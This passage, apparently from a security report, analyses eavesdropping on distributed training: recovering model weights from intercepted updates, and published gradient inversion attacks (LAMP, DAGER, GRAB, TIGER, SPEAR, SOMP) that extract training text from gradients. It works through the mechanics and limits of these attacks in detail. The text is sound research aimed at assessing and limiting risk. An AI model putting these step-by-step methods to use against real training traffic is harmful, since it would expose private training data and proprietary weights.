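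Douillard and colleagues used a peak inner learning rate of 0.0004, a decay setting of 0.1 and 500 local steps, which makes c about 0.02. So each pseudo-gradient contains about 2 percent of the weight that the eavesdropper is trying to find. The eavesdropper already knows how far the weight has moved since the start, which is S(t−1) = θ(0) − θ(t−1). Substituting this gives

$$g(t) + c\,S(t-1) = c\,\theta(0) + a(t)$$

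The eavesdropper knows the left side, and the right side contains θ(0). But a(t) is also unknown, and every new round adds another unknown a(t). In the one-weight example, the first g is 0.10, of which 0.04 would come from decay and 0.06 from the data. An eavesdropper who guessed 0.05 for the data part would calculate a starting weight of 2.5 instead of 2, because dividing by 0.02 makes any error 50 times larger.

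Averaging over many rounds would help if the data pushed the weight up and down at random. Over 500 steps, random pushes would move a weight by roughly 0.009, while weight decay would shrink a weight of 0.1 by 0.002. Averaging over eight workers and 128 rounds would reduce the random movement to about 0.0003, which is small enough to estimate the starting weight to within about 15 percent.

But the trace of the decay is clearest for weights that training hardly uses. For the weights that matter most, the pushes from the data are not random. Once training has settled on a useful value for a weight, the data pushes it away from zero each round by as much as the decay pulls it toward zero. The two cancel, so g averages zero and this method estimates the current weight as zero, whatever its true value is.

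It would work better for checking a guess about the initial weights. Suppose the eavesdropper has a list of possible seeds, and the initial weights have a typical size of 0.02. For each seed, they can generate a million of these weights and measure their correlation with the first pseudo-gradient. Under the same estimate of random pushes, the right seed would give a correlation of about 0.04, roughly 40 times what chance would usually produce. The same check could identify which public model a run started from.

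When the sites exchange gradients at every step, weight decay shrinks any error in the eavesdropper's starting weights. Each worker applies the decay itself after receiving the average gradient, and the eavesdropper does the same. AdamW's step u depends only on the gradients, so the eavesdropper can compute the same u as the workers, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. At a constant learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay setting of 0.1, about 8 percent of the error would be left after 64,000 steps. If the learning rate averaged half that value, about 28 percent would be left. With pseudo-gradients the error never shrinks, because the recorded updates already include the decay of the true weights.

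These results about weight decay are derived from the update rules, and no known experiment has tested them. The estimates depend on how closely real training updates resemble random steps, and on whether an eavesdropper knows the learning rate at each point in the run.

### A tap on one client's uplink

Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, tested an eavesdropper who adds up updates, and the attack failed almost completely. Their eavesdropper has much less information than the one described so far. In their setting, a server sends the shared model to several clients (the workers in federated learning), which train it on their own data and send back the results. The eavesdropper intercepts only the uplink, the traffic from one client to the server, and tries to keep track of that client's version of the model.

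Maity and Chakrabarti show that a client that reports its full weights, as in the widely used method FedAvg, has no protection, because even a tap that works only occasionally will eventually catch a complete model late in training. They concentrate on clients that report only the change in their weights, as in the method SCAFFOLD.

The earlier example with two workers and a starting weight of 1 shows how the error arises. The tapped client sends a change of +0.38, so an eavesdropper who knows the starting weight gets 1.38. (Maity and Chakrabarti subtract the old weights from the new, so the sign is the opposite of DiLoCo's.) But the tap misses the server's reply of 1.68. In the next round, the client trains from 1.68 to 1.93 and sends +0.25. The eavesdropper adds that to 1.38 and gets 1.63, which is 0.30 below the client's actual weight. The error equals the server's change to the client's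 weight between the two rounds, from 1.38 to 1.68.

Maity and Chakrabarti's equation 18 describes this for a tap that catches every uplink message. Let e₀ be the error in the eavesdropper's starting weights, p the probability that the server selects the client in a given round, and $r_k$ the error in the eavesdropper's estimate of the server's correction in round k. In the long run, the expected squared distance between the client's weights and the eavesdropper's copy is

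$$p(1-p)\sum_k \|r_k\|^2 + \Big\|\,e_0 + p\sum_k r_k\Big\|^2$$

The client's own reports don't appear in this formula because the eavesdropper has intercepted them all. The only sources of error are the starting weights and the server's corrections. An eavesdropper who knows both has e₀ = 0 and every $r_k$ = 0, so the whole expression is zero.

The paper's main theorem covers taps that catch each message with a probability γ below 1. It gives a lower bound on the long-run error:

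$$(1-p)\|s_t+r_t\|^2 + p\gamma\|s_t\|^2 + \frac{(1-p)\gamma}{1-\gamma}\|r_t\|^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\xi) + \|b_t\|^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the expected error in the eavesdropper's substitute for a missed report. Var(ξ) measures how much the client's most recent report varies depending on which rounds the server selected that client for, and $b_t$ is the average error built up since the start, including e₀. A weaker tap therefore adds errors from missed reports to the initial error and the errors from the server's corrections.

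### What the eavesdropper achieved on CIFAR-10

Maity and Chakrabarti tested the attack on LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They split the training images equally among eight clients, 6,250 each, and ran 30 rounds. In the basic version, the server selected five clients per round, and each made three passes over its images in batches of 128. Each of the other three versions changed one setting: all eight clients took part in every round, the clients made ten passes, or the batches contained eight images.

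The eavesdropper intercepted each report from one client with probability one half. When it missed a report, it used half of its previous estimate. It always assumed the server's corrections were zero, and Maity and Chakrabarti left better estimates to future work.

The client's model classified 55 to 63 percent of the test images correctly. An eavesdropper who started with all weights at zero got about 10 to 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten classes. When all eight clients took part, intercepting every report raised this only to about 13 percent. An eavesdropper who started from the client's model after its first round got 20 to 30 percent, which was still less than half the client's accuracy in most cases.

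Intercepting every report helped only a little, which fits equation 18, since the main problem was the missing starting values and corrections. Starting from zero is especially bad for a neural network because its random starting values are part of the finished weights. Good starting values helped, but the missed corrections still accumulated over 30 rounds.

Measurements by Douillard and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper on one uplink would find it hard to estimate the corrections from that client's own updates when the workers have different kinds of data. The size of the average pseudo-gradient fell with the square root of the number of workers, as it would if the workers' updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. If the directions were completely unrelated and the updates equally large, one worker's update would have a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the average of eight workers'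 updates and 0.71 with the average of two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers divided the data at random, the workers' updates were more alike, so updates from one uplink would be more useful for estimating the rest.

Maity and Chakrabarti conclude that sending changes instead of full weights offers inherent protection, even against an eavesdropper who intercepts a client's updates in every round. This holds for a tap on one client's uplink, but in their setup the server sends the full shared model back to the clients, so a tap on the same client's downlink would capture it immediately. If the server sent only the average changes, an eavesdropper who intercepted them and knew the starting weights could track the shared model exactly. A tap on both directions of an all-reduce between two sites gets the same information.

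A one-way tap is still realistic, because long-distance fiber links often use separate strands for the two directions and an attacker may have access to only one. Given the result, that attacker would probably get a poor copy of the model. The result has little bearing on an attacker who controls a router or switch that handles both directions.

A literature search found no larger test of an eavesdropper rebuilding a model from updates. The evidence is therefore a failed attack on a network tiny by modern standards, with important inputs missing, and cooperative systems that succeeded with every input available. The case that an eavesdropper with all the traffic and the starting weights could recover the model exactly rests on the update rule and those systems, not on a demonstrated attack.

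### The comparison with differential privacy

Maity and Chakrabarti also compared sending weight changes against using differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect what a client releases. Clients apply it by clipping large values and adding noise. The clients using differential privacy sent their full, noisy weights to the server, while the other clients sent exact changes.

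The eavesdropper no longer had any CIFAR-10 images for testing a stolen model, so it first had to recover some from the traffic. For the clients with differential privacy, the researchers let the eavesdropper intercept the full weights in rounds 28 and 29 and run a gradient inversion attack on the difference. For the other clients, the attack used the intercepted changes directly. The eavesdropper then tested the model copied from each kind of client on the images recovered from that client.

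The intercepted noisy models classified 13 to 38 percent of the recovered images correctly, while the models estimated from changes classified less than 1 percent correctly. Maity and Chakrabarti take this as evidence that sending changes protects the model better than differential privacy does, with no loss in the client's own accuracy.

The comparison is less informative than the scores make it look. A score below 1 percent is far worse than the 10 percent expected from random guessing, so it does not measure how little the eavesdropper knows about the model. Neither set of recovered test images was close to the originals, but the images recovered from exact changes had clearer outlines than those recovered from the noisy models. By that measure, differential privacy protected the training data better, which is its purpose.

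The privacy setting was also very weak. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, but the researchers used ε = 100 because lower values made the client's model much less accurate. A client that sends its full weights is sending a useful model whenever the noise is low enough to keep the model useful. The eavesdropper's advantage in this test came mainly from clients sending full weights. They could instead send only the changes to their weights, with the same kind of noise added.

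## Recovering training data from a single gradient

An update shows how a batch of training text changed the model, so someone who intercepts the update may be able to recover the text. Researchers have studied this problem, called gradient inversion, mostly in its easiest form, where the attacker has the exact gradient from one step on one small batch. Gradients sent between machines in data-parallel training usually come from much larger batches.

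In the one-weight model from earlier, with w at 1, the example with input 1 and correct output 3 gave a gradient of −2. An input of 2 with a correct output of 3 also gives −2, so the gradient alone does not identify the example. Suppose the model has a second trainable number, a constant b that starts at 0, and outputs wx + b. The slope for b is the error, wx + b − y, and the slope for w is x times the error. For the first example, both slopes are −2. Dividing the slope for w by the slope for b gives the input, 1. The error of −2 means the model's output of 1 was 2 too low, so the correct output is 3.

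A real model gives the attacker far more to work with. The base version of BERT, an early language model that many of these studies attack, has 110 million weights and represents each token with 768 numbers. A 20-token sentence therefore has about 15,000 unknown numbers, while its gradient has 110 million entries. Some attacks search for text that produces the same gradient, and others calculate the text from patterns in the gradient.

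### Searching for an input with the same gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the search. The attacker makes up an input x′ and a correct output y′ at random, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the intercepted gradient G. The attacker then adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce the squared distance between the two:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial\, \ell(F(x', W),\, y')}{\partial W} - G \right\|^2$$

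Here F is the model, W its weights at that step, and ℓ the error. This resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data changes. In the model with w and b, the intercepted slopes are −2 and −2. A guess of input 2 and output 3 gives slopes of −2 and −1, which are a squared distance of 1 from the intercepted ones. Changing the input to 1.5 reduces the distance to 0.31, and changing it to 1 reduces it to zero.

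Zhu and colleagues first attacked ResNet-56, an image classifier, and recovered digits, objects and faces that were almost identical to the originals. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They had to replace the network's usual activation function with a smoother one because the search differentiates the gradient itself. They also attacked small batches by adjusting one image at a time, and needed more steps for larger batches.

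Text is harder to recover because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a word slightly. Zhu and colleagues instead searched over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and converted each result to the nearest token in the vocabulary. They used BERT's gradients to recover three short passages from a conference website almost completely. All their experiments used models with random, untrained weights.

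Later attacks kept this approach and changed the details. Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who recovered images in 2020, compared gradients by cosine distance, which measures differences in direction and ignores length. For text, the main problem was that the search often found the right words in the wrong order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because a token's own embedding outweighs the information about its position. LAMP, a 2022 attack on BERT, addresses this by alternating the search with random reordering of the words and using a separate language model, GPT-2, to favor word orders that read like natural text.

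*DAGER* (2024), which introduces an attack of the second kind, includes a rerun of LAMP. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the original and recovered text, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in pairs of neighboring words, both out of 100. On sentences of four to nine words, LAMP scored 89.6 on ROUGE-1 and 51.9 on ROUGE-2 against BERT when the batch contained one sentence, and 52.9 and 13.1 when it contained eight. LAMP recovered "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night", which reveals most of the content but does not reproduce the sentence.

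### Tokens revealed by the embedding gradient

Some of the data is visible in the gradient without any search. A language model's embedding table has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the batch. The other rows have no effect on the error, so their gradients are exactly zero. An eavesdropper who knows which row belongs to which token can see which tokens were in the batch, even without knowing the model's weights.

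Zhu and colleagues call this leak shallow because it reveals the tokens but not their order. Some models also have a trainable embedding for each position. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier research used the gradient of these embeddings to recover the full text when the batch contained only one sequence.

The leak becomes less useful as the batch grows. A batch of half a million tokens contains nearly all the common words, so the eavesdropper learns much only from the presence of rare tokens. Many models also use the embedding table to predict the next token, so every row affects the error and the gradient no longer has rows of zeros. In fine-tuning, a developer can close the leak by freezing the table, which Feng and colleagues describe as a light defense that doesn't make the model less useful. The attacks in the rest of this section work without the embedding gradient.

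### How a linear layer's gradient contains its inputs

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix W. If token i enters the layer as the row of numbers $x_i$ and the error signal at the layer's output is the row $\delta_i$, the gradient for W is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_i x_i^{\top}\,\delta_i$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of $x_i$ multiplied by every entry of $\delta_i$. This is the same calculation as in the one-weight model, where the gradient was the input times the error.

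Suppose a batch contains two tokens, "cat" with the embedding (1, 0, 2) and "sat" with the embedding (0, 1, 1). Their error signals are (1, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 1). The gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\3&-1&1\\5&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

An eavesdropper sees only the matrix on the right. Each of its columns is a mixture of the two embeddings, so all three columns lie in the plane containing both embeddings. For every vector in this plane, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. In the first column, for example, 5 = 2 × 1 + 3.

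The eavesdropper can now test every word in the vocabulary. The embedding of "cat" passes because 2 = 2 × 1 + 0, and "sat" passes because 1 = 2 × 0 + 1. If "dog" has the embedding (1, 1, 1), it fails because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3, not 1. The test doesn't require the error signals, the correct outputs or the matrix W.

The attack works only if there are fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions. With a third token outside the plane, the columns could fill all three dimensions, and then every word would pass. Each token must also contribute an error signal that is not a combination of the others. In next-token prediction, the last token of a sequence has no next token to predict and affects no other prediction, so its error signal is zero and the attacker cannot recover that token.

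### How DAGER rebuilds sentences

DAGER applies this test to a language model's attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Each attention layer multiplies its inputs by a query matrix, whose gradient has the form above. For a decoder, which predicts text from left to right, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker calculates the space spanned by the columns of the first layer's query gradient, ignoring directions so weak that they could be rounding errors.
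2. For every token in the vocabulary, at every possible position, the attacker computes the input it would produce in the first attention layer. Tokens within 0.00001 of the space go on a list.
3. The attacker runs each possible first token through the first block of the model and tests the result against the query gradient of the second attention layer. The limit here is 0.001.
4. The attacker extends each surviving beginning by every token listed for the next position, tests the results in the same way, and repeats until no extension passes.

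Step 4 is possible because a token's representation in a decoder depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore confirm "the cat" before looking for "sat". Testing every possible batch would be infeasible, but extending sentences one token at a time keeps the number of tests manageable.

One experiment on GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, used a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens. The first-layer test reduced the possible starting tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left exactly the correct 32. In models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, the first attention layer's inputs contain no position information, so Step 2 gives one list of tokens for all positions, and the later steps must determine their order.

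The measured limits match the dimension rule. With 64 sentences per batch, *DAGER* reports a ROUGE-1 score of 100 on GPT-2 for sentences of four to nine words, but only 2.8 for movie reviews of 10 to 27 words, which contain more tokens in total. On Llama-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the attack scored 99.7 on batches of 128 reviews. One such batch took about five hours on a single GPU. In a single experiment, the attack also recovered a 512-token passage perfectly on GPT-2, while LAMP scored 10.1.

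Larger models leak more to this attack because they are wider. LoRA is an exception because the attacker sees only the gradients of the small added matrices. The attack then works only if the number of tokens is below the rank of those matrices, which is often a few hundred or less. At a rank of 256, *DAGER* reports scores of about 95.

DAGER works less well on encoders such as BERT, where each token's representation depends on the whole sentence. The attacker therefore has to test complete sentences, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. For batches of eight movie reviews, DAGER scored 37.1 on BERT, not far above LAMP's 27.3.

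### GRAB and TIGER

Two newer attacks deal with conditions that earlier ones left out. Feng and colleagues returned to the search method with GRAB, which they first presented at a security conference in October 2024. They explicitly considered an attacker who eavesdrops on the connection between a client and the server, and they attacked BERT with its embedding table frozen and dropout turned on. Dropout switches off a random selection of the model's internal values at each step to prevent overfitting. The attacker doesn't know which values were off, so even the correct text would not reproduce the intercepted gradient.

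GRAB treats the dropout pattern as another unknown and adjusts it together with the embeddings and labels for 2,000 steps. It then reorders the recovered words by trying substitutions one position at a time and keeping the four best versions. It repeats this cycle up to five times. Against RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-weight relative of BERT, searching for the dropout pattern raised the ROUGE-1 score from 7.1 to 74.1.

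GRAB also needs less information than LAMP, which starts with the correct label and length of every text. Without the labels or lengths, GRAB scored 80.7 on batches of two sentences and 53.8 on batches of 32, about the same as with them, though the attacker still knew the length of the longest sentence.

Scores for large batches can overstate how much text was recovered. At a batch size of 128, GRAB scored 39.7, but Feng and colleagues compared each original sentence with all the recovered ones and kept the best score. With 128 candidates, common words such as "the" would produce some overlap by chance. The corresponding ROUGE-2 score was 13.6, so most word pairs were missing.

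*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) combines the search with DAGER's test. It starts from random embeddings and gradually moves them toward the spaces that the gradients reveal, rather than checking whether each vocabulary token falls within a strict limit. It measures the distance in up to 15 layers at once, so an error in one layer matters less. Finally, it replaces each embedding with the nearest vocabulary token.

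For decoders, TIGER recovers one token at a time, with 500 random starts and 3,000 steps for each. The first tokens of different sequences tend to converge on the same word, so the attack penalizes repeats. For encoders, TIGER adjusts the whole batch together and also requires the recovered tokens to account for every direction in the gradient. Without this requirement, several recovered sequences were often copies of each other.

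Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on Wikipedia passages against two Google models, a decoder with 4 billion weights and an encoder with 300 million. On the decoder, DAGER already scored 85.8 on batches of eight 16-token sequences, and TIGER scored 92.2. The improvement was much larger on the encoder, where LAMP scored 23.3 on batches of 16 such sequences and TIGER scored 60.3. For a single 256-token sequence on the encoder, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score was 64.5, but its ROUGE-L score, which depends on word order, was only 26.5.

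The table compares results from the three papers. The tests differ in text, model and scoring, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Model | Batch size | Length of each text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP, rerun in *DAGER* | BERT (encoder) | 8 | 4–9 words | 52.9 |
| DAGER | BERT (encoder) | 8 | 4–9 words | 67.8 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 (decoder) | 32 | 10–27 words | 98.0 |
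| DAGER | Llama-2 7B (decoder) | 128 | 10–27 words | 99.7 |
| GRAB | BERT (encoder) | 1 | 5–9 words | 87.7 |
| GRAB | BERT (encoder) | 128 | 5–9 words | 39.7 |
| TIGER | Gemma-3 4B (decoder) | 8 | 16 tokens | 92.2 |
| TIGER | EmbeddingGemma 300M (encoder) | 16 | 16 tokens | 60.3 |

### The attacker needs the weights at that step

Every attack in the table assumes the attacker has the model's weights at the step that produced the gradient. A server in federated learning has them because it sends them out, but an eavesdropper has to obtain them.

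Without the right weights, a search can find an example that matches the intercepted gradient exactly but differs from the real training example. In the model with w and b, suppose the attacker believes that w is 0.5 when it is really 1. A guessed input of 1 and correct output of 2.5 then give the intercepted slopes of −2 and −2, but the correct output in the training data was 3. In a deeper model, wrong weights in the early layers would also distort the recovered inputs, because the inputs to later layers depend on those weights.

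Some attacks require more of the model than others. A search computes the full gradient, so it needs all the weights. DAGER's first two steps need only the embedding table and any position encoding or normalization before the first attention layer. Its later steps also need the first block. TIGER needs the blocks whose layers it uses, up to 15 in these tests.

This matters when a company fine-tunes a public model and leaves those first parts frozen, as is usual with LoRA. An eavesdropper could download those parts and list the tokens in a small batch at any point in the run, without learning the private weights. To put the tokens in order, they would need the current first block. This follows from the equations. The experiments in *DAGER* don't test it, because the attacker there always has the current model.

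An eavesdropper without such a shortcut has to recover the model first, either from intercepted weights or by adding up updates. If a server returns the new weights after each step, a tap on both directions of one worker's link captures that worker's gradient and the weights used to compute it.

An eavesdropper can use the averaged gradients from an all-reduce to track the model as it trains, but these averages are harder to invert than a single worker's gradient because they mix the data of all workers.

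### Other conditions for recovery

The attacks work best on the gradient of one step. A pseudo-gradient combines many steps, and the weights change between them, so no single set of weights produced the whole update. Even after one step, AdamW generally destroys the pattern that DAGER and TIGER use, because it divides each entry of the update by a different number before changing the weights.

An update that mixes several workers' data is harder to invert for the same reason that a larger batch is. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging the gradients of several clients is equivalent to training on one batch that contains all their data. In the model with w and b, if two workers each hold one of the two original examples, the average slopes are −3 and −2. A single example with input 1.5 and output 3.5, which neither worker has, would produce the same slopes.

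The batch therefore has to be small. DAGER and TIGER lose their signal when the number of tokens approaches the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-2 7B. Douillard and colleagues trained with DiLoCo on about half a million tokens per step, 128 times as many. The high scores in the table come from fine-tuning batches of at most a few thousand tokens, so they are weak evidence about pre-training batches of half a million.

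Dropout interferes with the attacks because the attacker cannot observe the random pattern of dropped units. GRAB's results show that using dropout is not enough to prevent recovery from a small batch. Higher dropout rates weakened GRAB further, but at a rate of 0.4 the model no longer learned the task.

DAGER depends most on exact values because its limits are strict, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works at 16-bit precision. *DAGER* reports scores above 99 on two Llama models at that precision. When Kalikman and colleagues ran DAGER on BF16 gradients, it recovered nothing, while TIGER's score on the decoder fell only from 99.1 to 94.5.

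The choice of limits might explain part of the disagreement. Kalikman and colleagues loosened DAGER's second limit to 0.1 but left the first at 0.00001. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, which could push correct tokens past such a small limit. The two tests also used different models and may have used different 16-bit formats. TIGER's score is the more useful evidence because it shows that the text could still be recovered from the rounded gradients. Cruder rounding and deliberate noise remove more information.

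An eavesdropper can compute a recovered text's gradient and compare it with the intercepted one. Feng and colleagues describe a close match as only indirect evidence that the text is correct, and they list the lack of a reliable check as a limitation of GRAB.

### Attacks that change the model

Zhu's attack, LAMP, DAGER, GRAB and TIGER are all passive, meaning that the attacker uses gradients from normal training without interfering in it. Other attacks assume a malicious server that changes the weights before sending them to a client, so that the client's gradient reveals more.

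A server that can choose the weights can separate examples that a normal batch would mix. In the one-weight model, the average gradient at the normal starting weight of 1 depends on both examples. At a weight of 3, the model outputs exactly the correct answer for the first example, which then contributes nothing, so the average depends only on the second. Decepticons, a 2022 attack by Liam Fowl and colleagues, used manipulated weights to recover text from GPT-2 with high accuracy, according to Feng and colleagues.

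A passive eavesdropper cannot alter the model a client receives, so results from malicious-server attacks overstate what a recording could reveal. An attacker who controls a switch could try to alter the model if the sites did not check their messages for tampering. Kalikman and colleagues note that a client may detect such a change by inspecting the model. Inspection would not reveal a passive recording, which leaves the model unchanged.

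## How batch size, worker count and local steps limit data recovery

The best results on recovering text from gradients come from batches of a few thousand tokens at most. A large pre-training run might use 4 million tokens per step, divided among several workers. With DiLoCo, each worker also trains for hundreds of steps before it sends anything. Larger batches, multiple workers and local steps all mean that an intercepted message combines the effects of much more text.

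### How much text a gradient could hold

For a large model, the size of the gradient does not by itself rule out recovering the whole batch. It takes 17 bits to identify one token in a vocabulary of 131,072, so a batch of 4 million tokens contains about 7 × 10⁷ bits. At 16 bits per value, the gradient of a model with 12 billion weights contains about 2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 2,800 times as many. Text is also predictable, so a good compression program would need far fewer than 17 bits per token.

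Having enough gradient entries is necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) gives the equivalent condition for numerical data. If a batch has B examples, each with d input values and one correct output, the attacker has B(d + 1) unknowns and needs at least that many gradient entries. For a batch of 4 million tokens, a search over embeddings of 8,192 numbers each would not meet this condition, because it would have 33 billion unknowns and only 12 billion gradient entries. The attacker would also have to use the fact that only 131,072 embeddings belong to real tokens, which means searching through combinations of tokens instead of adjusting numbers smoothly.

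Even for a single example, the equations are NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Wang, Lee and Lei avoid this problem by using fully connected networks with random weights. In a two-layer network, the gradient for each hidden unit's output weight measures the batch from a different random direction. The attacker combines these measurements into a three-dimensional array that splits into separate examples in only one way. The proof requires a wide network and a batch that is small compared with the number of input values. The result shows that even an untrained model's gradient can reveal a whole batch, but a language model partway through pre-training has neither random weights nor a small batch.

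### When tokens outnumber the layer's width

DAGER and TIGER stop working when a batch has too many tokens for the layer's width. In the earlier three-dimensional example, "dog" (1, 1, 1) failed the test because it was outside the plane of "cat" (1, 0, 2) and "sat" (0, 1, 1). If the batch also contains "ran" (1, 1, 0), "dog" passes because it equals one third of "cat" plus one third of "sat" plus two thirds of "ran". Every other word also passes, because it too can be written as a combination of these three.

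The same happens in a layer of width 8,192 once the batch contains 8,192 tokens with independent inputs. The test becomes less reliable before that point. With 8,000 tokens, 192 dimensions remain free, and a random wrong embedding lies about 15 percent of its own length from the space. With 8,191 tokens, the distance is about 1 percent, and rounding errors can hide it.

A batch of 4 million tokens has 488 tokens for each of the layer's 8,192 dimensions. In models with rotary position encoding, repeated words reduce this excess in the first layer, because every "the" enters as the same vector. But 4 million tokens of ordinary text would still contain far more than 8,192 different ones. From the second layer on, each occurrence has its own vector because the vector depends on the preceding words.

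Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, so each expert's gradient reflects fewer tokens. If every token used 8 of 256 experts, an average expert would process 125,000 tokens from this batch, which is still 15 times the width. The attention layers, which DAGER uses, would process all 4 million tokens.

This limit applies to the test, not to the information in the gradient. An 8,192-wide square weight matrix has 67 million gradient entries. At 16 bits each, they contain about 16 times as many bits as the text. An attack on larger batches has to use some other pattern in the gradient.

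### SPEAR's use of zeros

*SPEAR* (2024) describes an attack on fully connected networks that uses the zeros produced by ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. In an untrained network, ReLU turns each neuron off for about half of the inputs, and those inputs add nothing to the neuron's gradient. If a batch contains two images and a neuron is active for only one of them, the neuron's gradient is that image multiplied by a single number.

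For a batch of b images, the attacker looks for b − 1 neurons that are all off for the same image. The gradients of these neurons involve only the other images, which lets the attacker separate out the missing one. The attacker can't see which neurons were off, so they try random sets and check the results. A correct set gives an error signal in which about half the entries are zero, while a wrong set gives a mixture with few zeros. The bias gradients then give the correct scale.

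The chance that a random set works is roughly $b/2^{b-1}$, which is about one in 26,000 for 20 images, one in 670,000 for 25, and one in 6 × 10²⁷ for 100. *SPEAR* reports exact recovery of batches of up to about 25 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, in around a minute per batch. The networks had up to nine layers and up to 2,000 neurons per layer. Earlier passive attacks had recovered exact inputs only from batches of one.

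A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes each token as a separate input to its linear layers. A limit of 25 inputs would therefore mean 25 tokens, about one sentence, rather than 25 documents. Kalikman and colleagues add that the attack's dependence on ReLU makes it hard to apply to standard transformers.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with an optimization that moves toward directions with many zeros. If it finds too few of these directions, it returns only part of the batch. This could reduce the exponential amount of computation, but the attack begins with the same decomposition of the gradient, so the number of inputs still can't exceed the layer's width.

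### SOMP and batches of 128 texts

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, designed a passive attack for language models that treats the intercepted gradient as a sum of the gradients of whole texts. It has three stages:

1. The attacker scores every token in the vocabulary against parts of the first attention layer's gradient and patterns of near-zero values in another layer. The best-scoring 960 to 3,200 tokens go into a pool, with larger pools for larger batches.
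2. The attacker builds candidate texts from the pool, one token at a time. They keep the versions that best fit the second layer's gradient and that the model itself considers fluent.
3. The attacker calculates the gradient each candidate would produce, picks the one that best matches the intercepted gradient, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next. After each choice, they recalculate how much every chosen text contributes.

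The third stage is less sensitive to the layer's width because it compares candidates with the whole gradient, which has billions of entries, and 128 texts are few by comparison. But it can pick only texts that the second stage has produced. If the pool leaves out the right words, or an early mistake misdirects a candidate, the third stage cannot repair the text. Scores fell more when Li and Li removed this stage than when they removed any other part.

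The SOMP paper tested its attack on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. The hardest test used IMDB movie reviews, cut to at most 512 tokens. With a batch of eight reviews on GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1 and 73.5 on ROUGE-2, while DAGER scored 69.3 and 39.2. With 16 reviews, the paper reports 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER. It labels these scores ROUGE-L, but the table's IMDB scores for smaller batches match the ROUGE-2 scores in the paper's appendix, so the label is doubtful.

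SOMP's score rose slightly when the batch grew from 8 to 16 reviews, although more reviews should be harder to separate. With 16 reviews, the attacker also kept twice as many partial texts during the second stage. In a separate test with eight reviews, that change alone raised the score from 66.4 to 79.3, so some of SOMP's apparent resistance to larger batches comes from a wider search. On GPT-2, recovering 16 reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes, depending on the width of the search.

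Li and Li say that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, but they show the scores only in a chart. At 512 tokens per review, a batch of 128 would contain 65,536 tokens, which is 16 times the width of either model and far too many for DAGER's test to exclude anything.

The actual number of tokens may have been much lower, because the paper gives only the maximum length. In the original *DAGER* tests on GPT-2, the score fell to 2.8 on a batch of 64 short reviews totaling at most 1,700 words. Eight IMDB reviews of typical length contain about as many words, yet Li and Li report a ROUGE-1 score of 68.2 for DAGER on eight reviews with the same model. Either their reviews were unusually short or their test differed from the original. The batch of 128 is good evidence that an attacker can separate many texts, but weaker evidence of how many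 tokens they can recover.

A batch of 4 million tokens is 61 times as large as the largest test batch would be, even with every test sequence at the maximum length. The third stage would have to select only about four times as many texts as in that test, because 4 million tokens make 488 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The second stage would be much harder, since each candidate would have to be almost correct over a sequence 16 times as long.

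### What averaging over workers adds

If eight workers divide a batch of 4 million tokens equally, each gets 500,000. An eavesdropper who intercepts one worker's gradient before averaging has one-eighth as much text to separate, but that is still 61 times as many tokens as a layer with a width of 8,192 can distinguish. The run would need 489 workers to bring each worker's share below 8,192 tokens.

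Published attacks usually assume access to a single worker's update. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), the attacker intercepts the traffic between the server and one client. That traffic contains only that client's update, unless the workers mask their updates. Zhu and colleagues warned that when workers exchange gradients without a server, any participant can recover its neighbors' data.

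An all-reduce can reveal individual gradients even though it combines them into a sum. When two workers run one, each commonly sends half of its gradient to the other, which adds its own values and returns the sum. In the model with two trainable numbers, w and b, the first worker's slopes are −2 and −2 and the second's are −4 and −2. The first worker sends its slope for w, −2, and gets back −6. The second sends its slope for b, −2, and gets back −4. An eavesdropper who records both directions can subtract −2 from each sum and recover both gradients, although each worker sent only half of its gradient unsummed.

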